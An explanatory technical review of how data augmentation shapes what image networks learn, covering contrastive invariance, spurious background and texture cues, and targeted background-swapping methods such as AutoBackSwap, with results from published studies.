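loss = −log [exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ))]

where q is the embedding of one view, k⁺ that of its partner, and each k⁻ that of a view of another photograph. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. This is the ordinary classification loss with every photograph as a class of its own.

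Suppose τ is 0.2 and there are two other photographs to compare with. The table gives the loss, calculated from made-up similarities, for a network that encodes only the colours of a gull photograph and for one that encodes only the bird's shape.

| Encoded cue | Alterations | Similarity to partner | Similarity to each other photograph | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Crops | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
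| Colour | Crops and colour changes | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Shape | Either | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

When cropping is the only augmentation, relying on colour gives a lower contrastive loss than relying on shape, so training favours colour. If the augmentations also change the colours, shape gives the lower loss. A supervised network that ignores colour has a higher loss whenever colour separates two classes. The contrastive loss doesn't involve classes, so the augmentations alone determine what the network can discard.

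To test such a network, researchers usually freeze it and fit a linear classifier to its embeddings, using labelled images.

### Why crops need colour changes

SimCLR, an influential contrastive method from 2020, combines random resized crops with colour distortion and blur. In experiments, the combination of cropping and colour distortion was crucial. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colour histograms (counts of how many pixels have each colour), so unless the colours are distorted, a network can match the crops without recognising anything in the picture.

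*You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) reports that SimCLR loses 27.6 points of ImageNet accuracy when random resized crops are the only augmentation. BYOL, which pulls views together without comparing them with other photographs, loses 13.1 points. The difference fits the explanation, since a colour histogram is most useful for telling photographs apart.

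Cues other than colour can also make views easy to match. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pasted a random patch into the top left corner of every photograph, covering a ninth of its area. The patch identified the photograph but carried no information about its class. SimCLR's accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, fell from 70.2% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, stayed at about 56%. The SimCLR network was small and the patch was an extreme case, but the result shows that a contrastive network can learn little else once it has an easy way to match views.

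### What forced invariance discards

Colour changes prevent one shortcut but make colour less available for tasks that need it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured the same kind of loss for rotation. They trained MoCo, another contrastive method, on 100 ImageNet classes, then fitted a linear classifier to recognise which of four orientations a picture had. The classifier's accuracy was 61.1% after MoCo's ordinary training and 43.3% after training with random rotations, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the 100 classes also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

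One remedy, leave-one-out contrastive learning, gives each augmentation its own output layer. For the colour layer, the program makes an extra view with the same colour shift as the original view but a different rotation. Training makes the layer's outputs for these two views similar to each other and different from its outputs for views of the same photograph with other colour shifts. The colour layer can do this only if the layers below it preserve colour information. Another output layer still learns to ignore all the alterations.

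The fairest comparison uses the same augmentations (colour, rotation and texture changes) with both methods:

| Method | ImageNet, 100 classes | 1,010 species | Flowers, 10 examples per class | Corrupted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 77.9% | 39.5% | 81.1% | 47.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 78.5% | 41.7% | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| MoCo, several output branches | 80.8% | 43.4% | 80.5% | 48.3% |
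| Leave-one-out, several output branches | 82.2% | 45.9% | 81.9% | 48.0% |

Preserving the information that augmentation would otherwise discard raised accuracy by 2.2 to 2.5 points on species and by less on flowers. It slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images, so the information was useful for some tasks and harmful for others.

These figures combine three augmentations. To isolate the effect of colour, Xiao and colleagues added the colour branch's output to features trained to ignore all three. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 42.9% on species and from 77.6% to 79.5% on flowers. However, adding the rotation or texture branch instead improved species accuracy by similar amounts, so some of the gain may come from having more features. On 200 bird species, leave-one-out training reached 39.6%, compared with 36.7% for MoCo, but it also used rotation, which MoCo did not. Forced colour invariance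 probably makes similar species harder to distinguish, but these experiments don't show by how much.

### Crops and photographs of single objects

Training a model to give two crops of an image similar embeddings makes sense if both show the same object. But in a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a couch and the other a refrigerator, and the loss still rewards similar embeddings. In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) suspected that contrastive methods had worked so well because most ImageNet photographs show a single object near the centre.

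To test this, they trained MoCo separately on 118,000 everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, on the same number of single objects cut out of COCO scenes, and on a similar number of ImageNet photographs. They then measured how well a linear classifier recognised objects in another dataset, Pascal, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training images | Score on whole photographs | Score on single objects |
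|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cut out of COCO scenes | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet photographs | 62.3 | 73.9 |

The network trained on scenes did best on whole photographs, where furniture and background help predict which objects are present, and worst on single objects, where those hints are missing. Training on cut-out objects gave the best result on single objects, even though the cut-outs contain far fewer pixels than the scenes.

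Part of that advantage could come from training and testing on the same kind of picture, so Purushwalkam and Gupta also used whole photographs that contained either a table or a chair but not both. Training on cut-out objects still gave the better score, but only by 74.9 to 73.6. Cropping scenes seems to make objects harder to tell apart, though the effect is modest.

Cropping also helped make MoCo's features more invariant to occlusion than those of a supervised network (84.2% against 80.9% of the maximum score), because a crop often hides part of an object. MoCo's features were less invariant to changes of viewpoint (85.2% against 89.5%), which cropping can't imitate. They also differed more between individual objects of the same category, as expected from a loss that pushes the features of each photograph away from those of all others, including photographs of the same category.

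Video can supply natural changes of viewpoint. Purushwalkam and Gupta used frames at least 40 frames apart as the two views, which clearly helped recognition only when the views followed the same region. With whole frames, ImageNet accuracy fell from 30.3% to 29.3%. When they also tracked regions through the video and matched those, accuracy rose to 36.5% and viewpoint invariance rose from 81.6% to 85.0%.

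### Backgrounds that link different classes

A crop of a waterbird photograph may keep the lake and lose most of the bird. The result could equally have come from a photograph of a landbird over water, so matching crops may teach a network to group images by background. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, estimated how often augmentation blurs such distinctions. They trained classifiers to tell two groups of images apart and measured their error on augmented images:

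| Dataset | Error between classes with the same spurious cue | Error within a class with different spurious cues |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% |
| Coloured digits | 31.6% | 8.3% |
| CelebA (faces) | 10.4% | 3.7% |
| MetaShift (objects in different contexts) | 16.3% | 13.6% |

In all four datasets, augmented images were easier to confuse with images that shared their spurious cue than with images that shared their class. However, the errors include any mistakes the classifiers would make on unaltered images. Birds may be harder to tell apart than backgrounds, so the table probably overstates the effect of augmentation.

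A simplified model shows why such confusion matters. Take two classes and two backgrounds, with equally many images in each of the four groups. Let r be the probability that two views of one photograph look as if they came from the same group. Let s be the probability that they seem to share only the background, c only the class, and o neither. A variant of the contrastive loss then encodes the two cues with the strengths

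background: √(r + s − c − o)

class: √(r + c − s − o)

If r is 0.6, s is 0.25, c is 0.1 and o is 0.05, the strength is 0.84 for the background and 0.63 for the class. The background is stronger whenever s is larger than c, even though background and class are uncorrelated in this model. The class is still encoded, but a linear classifier needs larger weights to use it.

If the model is right, balancing the groups probably won't solve the problem, and most of the experiments support this. Hamidieh and colleagues trained networks with SimSiam, a method that matches views of the same photograph without comparing them with other photographs, and fitted the final linear classifier to balanced data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Discarding images during self-supervised training until all groups were the same size raised it by only 0.5 points. On a version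 of CIFAR-10 with a spurious cue, the same step lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.4 points. On CelebA, however, repeating images from the smaller groups raised it by 4.1 points.

These networks started from random weights, and Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, so some of the poor accuracy may come from weak features in general. Changing the network improved accuracy more than changing the images did. For one of the two views, the method set the smallest weights in the last layers to zero, so that training could rely less on what those layers had learned. Worst-group accuracy rose to 56.3% on Waterbirds and from 42.3% to 79.6% on MetaShift.

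### Training with little more than crops

Augmentation can discard useful information and link images through their backgrounds, so it matters how much of it self-supervised training needs. Moutakanni and colleagues tested this with the method behind DINOv2. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's, and to predict the teacher's embeddings of hidden patches. The method takes two large and eight small crops of each photograph and normally changes the colours, blur and orientation of each crop separately.

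The table compares four versions of the augmentations, using a vision transformer trained on 142 million images. "Shared" applies the same flips and colour changes to all crops of a photograph, so training images still vary but training does not directly reward the network for ignoring those changes. The last version also drops the random resizing, so all objects keep their scale.

| Augmentation | ImageNet | iNaturalist species |
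|---|---|---|
| Full, separate for each crop | 84.4% | 73.6% |
| Full, shared by all crops | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| Random resized crops only | 83.5% | 71.1% |
| Crops at a fixed scale only | 83.4% | 71.4% |

Removing every augmentation except fixed-scale crops and hidden patches lowered ImageNet accuracy by one point. The accuracy gap between applying the same changes to all views of an image and changing each view separately shrank with more data, from 1.3 points with ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs to 0.4 points with 142 million. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by making the training set more varied, and that invariance matters less.

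Applying the same changes to both views doesn't completely separate these two effects. The average similarity between embeddings of altered copies was 0.69 with separate changes, 0.64 with shared ones and 0.56 with fixed-scale crops, so sharing removed less than half of the extra invariance. Xiao and colleagues had also given both views the same rotation, but the network recovered only about 2 of the 18 points it had lost in recognising orientation, and its accuracy on objects fell further.

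Training settings explain part of the disagreement with earlier work. With settings meant for long training on large datasets, a network trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs with resized crops alone reached 49.6%. Settings meant for short training raised this to 78.7%, and changing only the learning rate gave 74.2%. A researcher who tried only the first settings would have concluded that colour changes were essential.

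The effect on other tasks was mixed. Moutakanni and colleagues trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and tested on kinds of images not used in training. Fixed-scale crops beat full augmentation on five of six satellite and medical datasets, by up to 2.5 points. They also raised accuracy on traffic signs from 80.3% to 85.1%, but lowered it on logos from 80.1% to 76.9%. Resized crops without colour changes reached only 76.3% on traffic signs, so the improvement must come from keeping a fixed scale, not from preserving colour. Preserving colour also didn't help with species in the table above, although the earlier contrastive experiments suggest it would. The benefit of the extra variety from colour changes may outweigh the loss of colour information.

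Even with larger datasets, augmentation still matters at some model sizes. The gap between full augmentation and the best version without colour changes grew from 0.6 points for smaller transformers to 1.5 for the largest one tested. Full augmentation also gave better results when training was short. None of these tests measured worst-group accuracy. A crop can keep the lake in a photo and cut out the bird, so training on crops alone could preserve the link between images with similar backgrounds.

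### What current models use

*DINOv3* (2025) presents Meta's successor to DINOv2, a model with 6.7 billion weights. Most of its training images come from a set of 1.689 billion, selected from about 17 billion Instagram images. The model again trains on two large and eight small crops, and its training randomly rescales the coordinates that encode each patch's position. A tenth of the training batches contain only ImageNet photographs, which ensures that the model still sees some object-centred pictures.

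The public recipe still includes the usual colour changes. *Growing to See* (2026) trains networks on ImageNet with that recipe, using colour jitter, greyscale conversion, blur, solarising and flips. Its large crops keep 32% to 100% of a picture and its small crops keep 5% to 32%, as in DINOv2. *HERO* (2026) describes a network for microscope images of tissue that uses DINOv3's methods. In its second stage of training, a frozen earlier copy of the network provides the target. This copy receives crops without colour changes because these crops give a cleaner target. The student's views evidently still include colour changes.

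Hand-chosen invariances are no longer necessary for high accuracy, but they save training time and help large networks. They can also discard information that a later task needs. This risk is greater for medical or satellite images, so it is worth comparing the full set of augmentations with cropping alone for them.

Image-text models match each picture with its caption instead of with a second view, so a caption that mentions a red car encourages the network to preserve colour. *DINOv3* reports that two leading models of this kind from 2025, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, were trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. Captions can also carry spurious correlations, but they may give less support to cues that nobody describes.

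In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) tested reliance on shortcuts using chest X-rays with added symbols that usually matched the diagnosis. They trained one network on diagnoses and another on radiology reports, then trained both further on a small set of clean X-rays. In the test images, each disease's symbol appeared only on X-rays of patients without that disease. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network trained on diagnoses scored 0.012 and the one trained on reports scored 0.648. Without symbols, they scored about 0.81 and 0.80. The report-trained network had also learned to match two augmented views of each X-ray, so the text may not explain the whole difference. Before the extra training on clean images, the report-trained network scored 0.165, so it too had learned to rely heavily on the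 symbols.

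## When does standard augmentation fail to remove a spurious correlation?

Standard augmentation removes a spurious correlation only if it makes the spurious cue useless for predicting the label and leaves the core cue usable. Colour changes can do this when the spurious cue is a tint, and noise or blur can when it is a fine texture, but none of the usual transformations does this for a background scene. Augmentation may still help in such cases by making the spurious cue harder to learn. But in one comparison, crops and flips made networks rely more on webs to recognise spiders, even though they raised accuracy by eight points.

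### The condition for removing a cue

Let s(x) be the value of the spurious cue in image x, such as "water" or "land" for the background. An augmentation t removes the correlation if the cue in the altered image no longer changes the probability of any label:

P(y | s(t(x))) = P(y)

In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of all images show a waterbird, but 85% of images with a water background do. An augmentation that removed the correlation would have to bring the 85% down to 23%. It would also have to leave the bird recognisable, because blanking out every image would remove the correlation but leave the network nothing to learn from.

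Augmentation that hides a cue in some images leaves it just as predictive in the rest. Suppose a colour tint matches the label in 95% of photographs. If the program converts half the photographs to greyscale, the network has to classify those without the tint, but the tint still matches the label in 95% of the others. The network can therefore learn to use shape for grey pictures and colour for the rest. If the program instead gives half the photographs one of two tints at random, the tint matches the label in only 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5% of all photographs. The network can't distinguish the random tints from the original ones, so the tint becomes a weaker cue in every picture.

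Augmentation can also fail because the transformation's range is too narrow. Red has a hue of 0 on the colour circle and green a hue of 1/3. If one class is red and the other green, random hue shifts of up to 0.1 in either direction leave the two classes with separate ranges of hue, so a network can still tell them apart by colour. Shifts drawn evenly from the whole circle make their hues indistinguishable.

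### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) describes this condition in causal terms. In its example, the country where a photograph was taken influences both the animal and the landscape in it. Photographs from Switzerland are more likely to show cows and green pastures than camels and deserts. The country is a hidden common cause, so landscape and animal are correlated although neither causes the other.

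The direct way to break this link is an intervention, such as moving a cow to a desert and photographing it there. That is rarely practical, so Ilse and colleagues ask when altering an existing photograph gives the same result. They write an image as x = f(h_d, h_y), where h_d stands for the features that come from the setting and h_y for those that come from the label. The augmentation simulates an intervention if

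aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

where do(h_d) means replacing the setting's features with random ones. In other words, altering the finished picture must have the same effect as changing the setting before taking it.

Rotating a digit meets this requirement when the angle is the spurious cue, because a rotated picture of a 4 looks like a 4 that someone wrote at that angle. Shifting the hues of a desert photograph doesn't meet it, because the shift may turn the sand green but also recolours the camel and leaves the dunes in place.

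Ilse and colleagues point out that in real applications one usually cannot check whether an augmentation covers all the features of the setting, or whether it also damages features of the label. They simulated both problems with a linear regression on ten values, five from the setting and five from the label. Adding strong noise to all five setting values lowered the error to that of a regression without those values. Adding noise to three of them was enough to lower the error below that of training without augmentation. Noise on the label values raised the error, but some combinations of noise on both kinds of values still gave a lower error than no augmentation. The result in the two-cue linear model, with one core and one spurious cue, likewise depended on which cue received more noise relative to its size.

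Another method chooses augmentations when the training images come from several known sources, or domains. For each augmentation on a list, it trains a classifier to recognise an image's domain. It then selects the augmentation that makes this hardest, along with any others that make it about as hard. The list included flips, rotation, shifts, scaling, shear and the usual colour changes.

The evaluation used three datasets and, for each, tested the method on a domain absent from training. One dataset has digits at four angles, and the mix of digits varies between angles. Another, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object.

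The third dataset contained coloured digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

| Dataset | No augmentation | Selected augmentations | All augmentations on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 95.9% (rotation) | 70.5% |
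| Coloured digits | 17.1% | 74.1% (hue, shifts) | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 74.9% (brightness, contrast, saturation, hue) | 58.8% |

A quarter of the labels on the coloured digits are wrong, so a network that recognised every shape perfectly would score only 75%. The selected augmentations therefore removed nearly all the damage from the colour cue. They also lowered accuracy on the training domains from 87.4% to 72.1%, so someone who compared the two networks on images like the training images would have chosen the one that relied on colour.

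Applying every augmentation on the list gave lower accuracy than applying only the selected ones on all three datasets, and lower accuracy than no augmentation on two of them. Ilse and colleagues suggest that some combinations destroy core cues. On PACS, random rotations alone drastically reduced accuracy, probably because they removed upright orientation as a useful cue.

The selection method checks only whether the domain becomes harder to recognise. An augmentation that blanked out every image would score best on this test, so the list of candidate augmentations has to exclude any that destroy the core cue.

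### Four cues and six transformations

The same reasoning shows which standard transformations can remove which cues. The table covers four spurious cues, each paired with one class in most training images: a tint over the whole image, a small mark in a corner, a background scene, and a fine surface texture such as the weave of a cloth under the object.

| | Colour tint | Corner mark | Background scene | Fine texture |
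|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | No, every crop keeps it | Partly, many crops lose the mark | No, and small crops may lose the object instead | No, small crops keep texture but lose outlines |
| Flip | No | Only if the classes have the mark on different sides | No, a mirrored lake is still a lake | No |
| Rotation | No | Only if the classes differ in the mark's position | No, a tilted lake is still a lake | No, it changes only the direction of the pattern |
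| Colour change | Yes, if the range is wide and colour isn't the core cue | Only the mark's colour | Only the scene's colours | No, the pattern of light and dark stays |
| Noise | No, it averages out over large areas | Only if the mark is faint | No | Yes, if the core cue is coarser |
| Blur | No | Only small lettering, and a smudge remains | No, layout and colours stay | Yes, if the core cue is coarser |

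An augmentation's *coverage* is the set of spurious cues that it makes independent of the label. Combining transformations widens the coverage, but not necessarily enough to include the background scene. An augmentation strong enough to hide a lake's colour, ripples and shoreline together would probably also hide the bird in the image.

Each "yes" in the table also depends on how often and how strongly the program applies the transformation. Torchvision's default blur, for example, leaves some pictures practically sharp, and in those the texture still predicts the label.

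Random cropping often removes a mark in the corner of an image. If crops cover the usual 8% to 100% of the image's area, and are assumed to be square for simplicity, only about a third contain any part of a 20-by-20-pixel mark in the corner of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The network therefore has to classify most crops without the mark. But the mark still predicts the label as well as before in the crops where it is visible, because cropping does not randomise the cue.

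Flipping images can remove a spurious correlation between a mark and a class only if the correlation lies in the mark's position. If cats have the mark on the left and dogs on the right, flipping half the pictures makes both sides equally common in both classes. This fails if the mark contains writing, because mirrored letters show which pictures were flipped. If only cats have the mark, flipping leaves the correlation in place.

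### A cue that moves but stays informative

An augmentation that fails the condition can still help. Shen and colleagues tested this on the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. They generated one row of random values and added it to a single colour channel of some training images, always in the upper half of cat pictures and the lower half of dog pictures.

They compared three ways of training:

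- *No augmentation*: the program always used the central 28 by 28 pixels.
- *Random crops*: the program cut out 28 by 28 pixels at a random position, which spread the added row over five possible positions.
- *Moving only the row*: the program shifted the row by up to two pixels in either direction and then used the central crop, so the rest of the picture stayed the same.

When the row was next to the middle of the image in both classes, at row 15 for cats and row 16 for dogs, random shifts made most of its positions overlap between the classes. After cropping, it appeared in rows 11 to 15 for cats and rows 12 to 16 for dogs, so a rule based on its exact position would be right for only 60% of the images that contained it. With either augmentation, test accuracy stayed about the same for almost every share of training images that contained the row.

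With the row in positions 12 and 19, or 9 and 22, the shifts were too small for the two classes to overlap, so the row's position still identified the class perfectly. Even so, both augmentations could improve test accuracy. Shen and colleagues conclude that moving the row made it harder to learn, which let the network learn more about the animals. Random crops sometimes helped more than moving only the row, probably because they also shift the useful features.

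This is good evidence that augmentation can weaken a shortcut without removing the correlation, because one of the augmentations changed only the row's position. However, the test images had no added row, so the experiment measured how well networks recognised cats and dogs without the cue, not whether a row in the wrong half would still mislead them.

### Features learned and features used

A network can misclassify waterbirds over land either because it never learned to recognise the birds or because it recognises them but gives more weight to the background. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) distinguished between these explanations in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by retraining only the last layer.

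They trained a network in the ordinary way. Then they discarded its last layer, which turns the embedding into class scores, and kept all the others fixed. They trained a new last layer on images in which every combination of label and spurious cue was equally common. Because the spurious cue didn't predict the label in these images, the new layer had to use whatever information about the core cue the embedding contained.

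This raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1% for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained further on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and 94% of blond people were women, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.0% to 89.4%. The networks had evidently learned the core cue but relied on it too little.

Izmailov and colleagues then trained networks with five augmentation policies and retrained the last layer of each. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two datasets whose images look less like ordinary photographs. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, grouped by world region. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays, which the networks used to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining. For the X-rays, it instead gives the probability of ranking an ill patient above a healthy one,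 for whichever group of ill patients scored lower.

| Augmentation | Waterbirds | CelebA | Satellite images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 42% | 68% |
| Random crops and flips | 89% | 88% | 42% | 70% |
| Mixup, with crops and flips | 90% | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| Random erasing | 87% | 89% | 43% | 75% |
| AugMix | 91% | 90% | 43% | 74% |

Random crops and flips made no difference on three of the four datasets, but the crops were mild. The code printed in the paper sets a minimum crop area of 70% instead of the usual 8%, so stronger cropping might still make a difference.

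AugMix was best or within one point of the best everywhere. Mixup hurt performance on satellite images, and Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending such detailed pictures makes training too hard. Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. The same network with random crops and flips reached 91.1% on Waterbirds in Izmailov and colleagues' comparison of training methods, two points more than in this table.

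They have a plausible explanation for the low score of random erasing on Waterbirds. The bird takes up little of the picture, so a blank rectangle is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background, which encourages the network to use the background. To check this, they fitted a last layer to predict the background instead of the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.8% with random erasing and 91.4% without augmentation. The accuracy without augmentation varied by half a point between runs, so the difference is weak support for their explanation.

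Waterbirds is also a poor test of what a network learns during training. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, with no Waterbirds training images, reached 88.2% after its last layer was replaced. All five augmentation policies came within three points of that. The network had already learned most of what it needed from ImageNet, whatever the augmentation.

The table gives accuracy only after retraining, so it measures what the networks learned. An augmentation could still change how much the original last layer relies on the background. Weight decay had a similar effect on CelebA. Without weight decay, worst-group accuracy was about five points below the best setting before retraining, but the highest of any setting after retraining. Retraining also needs extra images whose spurious cues are known, so it can't replace augmentation when nobody has identified the shortcut.

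### Shortcuts in medical images

The chest X-rays contain a naturally occurring shortcut. Most of the patients in CXR-14 with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A network can detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and then it does much worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

Augmentation helped more here than on any other dataset in the comparison, by up to seven points. According to the condition above, crops and flips shouldn't remove the shortcut, because a flip leaves the drain visible and a crop that keeps at least 70% of the picture will usually contain some of the drain. Random erasing can cover the drain in some pictures, but the drain remains informative in the others.

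The improvement may have little to do with the drain. Augmentation often improves a network's performance overall, and the comparison gives only one score for each policy. Determining whether the network relied less on the drain would require comparing the gains for patients with and without drains.

Retraining the last layer also helped less than on Waterbirds and CelebA, raising the score from 68.8% to 71.6%. Izmailov and colleagues could not balance the groups because they knew of no healthy patients with a drain in the dataset, so they fitted the new layer to all the validation images, in which a drain was still a sign of illness. Standard augmentation cannot supply the missing group either, because no crop, rotation or colour change can add a drain to a healthy patient's X-ray.

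Other medical shortcuts affect the whole image. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions diagnostic classifiers that relied on image quality. If two hospitals' scanners differ in contrast, noise or sharpness, photometric changes could remove those differences if their range covers both scanners and they don't hide signs of disease. Cropping could remove a local cue, such as the metal token in the pneumonia example, but it would leave the scanner differences throughout the remaining image.

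### How crops and flips strengthened the web cue

Most experiments on shortcuts start with a cue the researchers already know. In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) instead searched for cues on which two training methods differ. Using Living17, a set of animal photographs from ImageNet, they compared ResNet-18 networks trained with horizontal flips and torchvision's default random resized crop to ResNet-18 networks trained without augmentation. Average test accuracy was 89% with augmentation and 81% without.

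The search works by comparing which training images matter for each test image:

1. Train many networks with each method, each on a random part of the training set.
2. For each test image and each method, fit a linear formula that predicts how well a network will classify the image from which training images it received. This gives a list of weights θ, one for each training image.
3. Scale every list to length 1. From the list for the augmented networks, θ₁, subtract the part it shares with the list for the others, θ₂. The remainder is θ₁ − (θ₁·θ₂)θ₂.
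4. Find the main directions in which these remainders vary, and collect the test images that fit each direction best.
5. Inspect these images for a common property.

Suppose networks trained with and without augmentation both classify a photograph of a spider correctly. If the augmented networks do so mainly because of training photographs of webs, and the others mainly because of training photographs of similar spiders, the web photographs will stand out in the remainder. The method can therefore find a difference even when both kinds of network give the same answer.

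One direction led to test images of spiders on webs, and another to images of salamanders with yellow dots on black skin. Shah and colleagues tested whether the networks used these patterns by laying a faint web or yellow dots over test images and measuring the change in the networks' average confidence.

| Added pattern | Class | Rise in confidence with augmentation | Rise without augmentation |
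|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | 11 to 15 points | 1 point |
| Yellow dots | Salamander | 14 points | 2 points |

The paper gives the rise for the web as 11, 13 and 15 points in different places, possibly for overlays of different strength. All three are far above the one-point rise without augmentation. Making the patterns more visible widened the difference between the two kinds of network.

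The web is the worse of the two cues. It is spurious, because a spider without a web is still a spider. The yellow dots are part of the salamander, so relying on them is a preference for texture and may often be reasonable.

Small crops that show only part of a web or a patch of dotted skin probably explain both effects, much as they explain the confusion between academic gowns and mortarboards. Shah and colleagues did not test crops and flips separately, but a flip alone cannot produce an image of a web without its spider.

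The experiment shows that a standard augmentation recipe can strengthen a spurious cue while raising average accuracy by eight points, but it doesn't show that augmentation increases reliance on spurious cues in general. The method searches for the largest differences between two groups of networks, so the web and the dots are not typical examples. It also found directions that mattered only to the unaugmented networks, so augmentation had made some training patterns less important. A rise of 11 points in average confidence may also change few predictions.

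### Do planted cues exaggerate the failure?

Researchers planted the cues in many of these experiments, and networks can be unusually likely to rely on planted cues. In the coloured digits, colour matched the label in about 85% of the training images, whereas shape could predict it in only 75%, so a network that minimises its training loss should rely more on colour. The row added to the cat and dog pictures was identical in every image, unlike any real background. Accuracy of 17% on the coloured digits is therefore a poor guide to how badly a network will do with a natural cue.

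However, planted cues can be unusually easy to remove. Random hue shifts removed the colour cue from the coloured digits almost completely because it was a single, known property. A natural background combines colours, textures and shapes, and someone choosing augmentations may not know which of them the network uses. Experiments with planted cues may therefore overestimate both how much a network relies on a shortcut and how easy the shortcut is to remove.

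Naturally occurring cues also cause failures after augmentation. *Better May Not Be Fairer* (2023) used about 20,000 human annotations to group the test photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by background colour. Accuracy differed between these groups even in networks with human-level accuracy overall, and the differences remained with augmentation or pretraining on ImageNet. Photographs with some backgrounds may be harder to classify, so this is weaker evidence of a shortcut than an experiment that changes only the background. Networks trained on ImageNet also respond to a watermark that occurs naturally in photographs of cartons.

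Even Waterbirds contains cues that its creators didn't plant. Shah and colleagues used their method to compare networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds with networks pretrained on ImageNet. Adding a small yellow square raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 points in the networks trained from scratch but lowered it in the pretrained ones. Adding human faces to the background raised that confidence by up to 4 points in the pretrained networks and had no significant effect on the others. An augmentation that randomised water and land backgrounds perfectly could still leave the link between yellow birds and the label "landbird" intact.

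## Does augmentation aimed at a known spurious cue work better?

Augmentation aimed at a known spurious cue usually works much better than standard augmentation. On Waterbirds, pasting the birds onto random backgrounds raises worst-group accuracy from about 75% to more than 92%, while stronger standard augmentation doesn't improve it. But if the photographs contain a second spurious cue, countering only one can make some images harder to classify. An edit that changes the object as well as the cue gives the network a wrong label to learn from.

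### Ways to change a single cue

*Targeted augmentation* alters one known cue and tries to leave the object alone. How it does this depends on the cue:

- For a background, the program needs a mask, which marks each part of the picture as object or background. It cuts out the object, fills the hole it leaves, and pastes the object onto the background of another photograph.
- For a watermark, it overlays random text at a random position and size on photographs of every class.
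- For a texture, it uses style transfer, as in the experiments on shape bias.
- For a cue that is hard to cut out, such as a person's gender, a generative model redraws part of the picture.

The replacement background must not depend on the label, because a program that moved every gull from a lake to a forest would only reverse the correlation.

### AutoBackSwap

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automated the replacement of backgrounds. Their method, AutoBackSwap, works as follows on Waterbirds:

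1. A person takes 287 of the 4,795 training images, divides each into a grid of 16 by 16 squares, and marks the squares that contain the bird.
2. A small network learns from these images to find the bird, then makes a mask for every training image.
3. The program cuts out each bird, and a generative network called AOT-GAN fills the hole. This gives one collection of birds and another of empty backgrounds.
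4. For each training example, the program draws a bird at random and slightly resizes, shifts and rotates it.
5. It draws one of the two classes with equal probability, takes a random background from that class's photographs, and pastes the bird onto it. The label is that of the bird.

The backgrounds don't need to be labeled as water or land. The same share of each class is on the matching background, so drawing the class with equal probability gives both kinds of bird a water background half the time. This meets the condition for removing the cue.

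Roder and Schweighofer tested the method on the full training set and again without the 240 images that show a bird on the "wrong" background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training | All images | Without the 240 mismatched images |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and random resized crops | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| The same plus Mixup, CutMix and colour jitter | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
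| AutoBackSwap | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Last-layer retraining needs examples in which the bird and the background disagree, so it fails when there are none. AutoBackSwap makes its own.

The stronger standard augmentation halved worst-group accuracy on the reduced training set. It also lowered worst-group accuracy in all six versions of Spawrious, a set of artificial images of four dog breeds against six kinds of background. In one version, it fell from 89.1% to 31.6%. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that these augmentations make networks rely more on the background. On Waterbirds, accuracy on ordinary validation images stayed about the same, so the network had still learned to classify those images.

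AutoBackSwap improved on ordinary training in five of the six Spawrious versions and made no real difference in the sixth. In the hardest version, with two backgrounds per breed, worst-group accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 64.3%.

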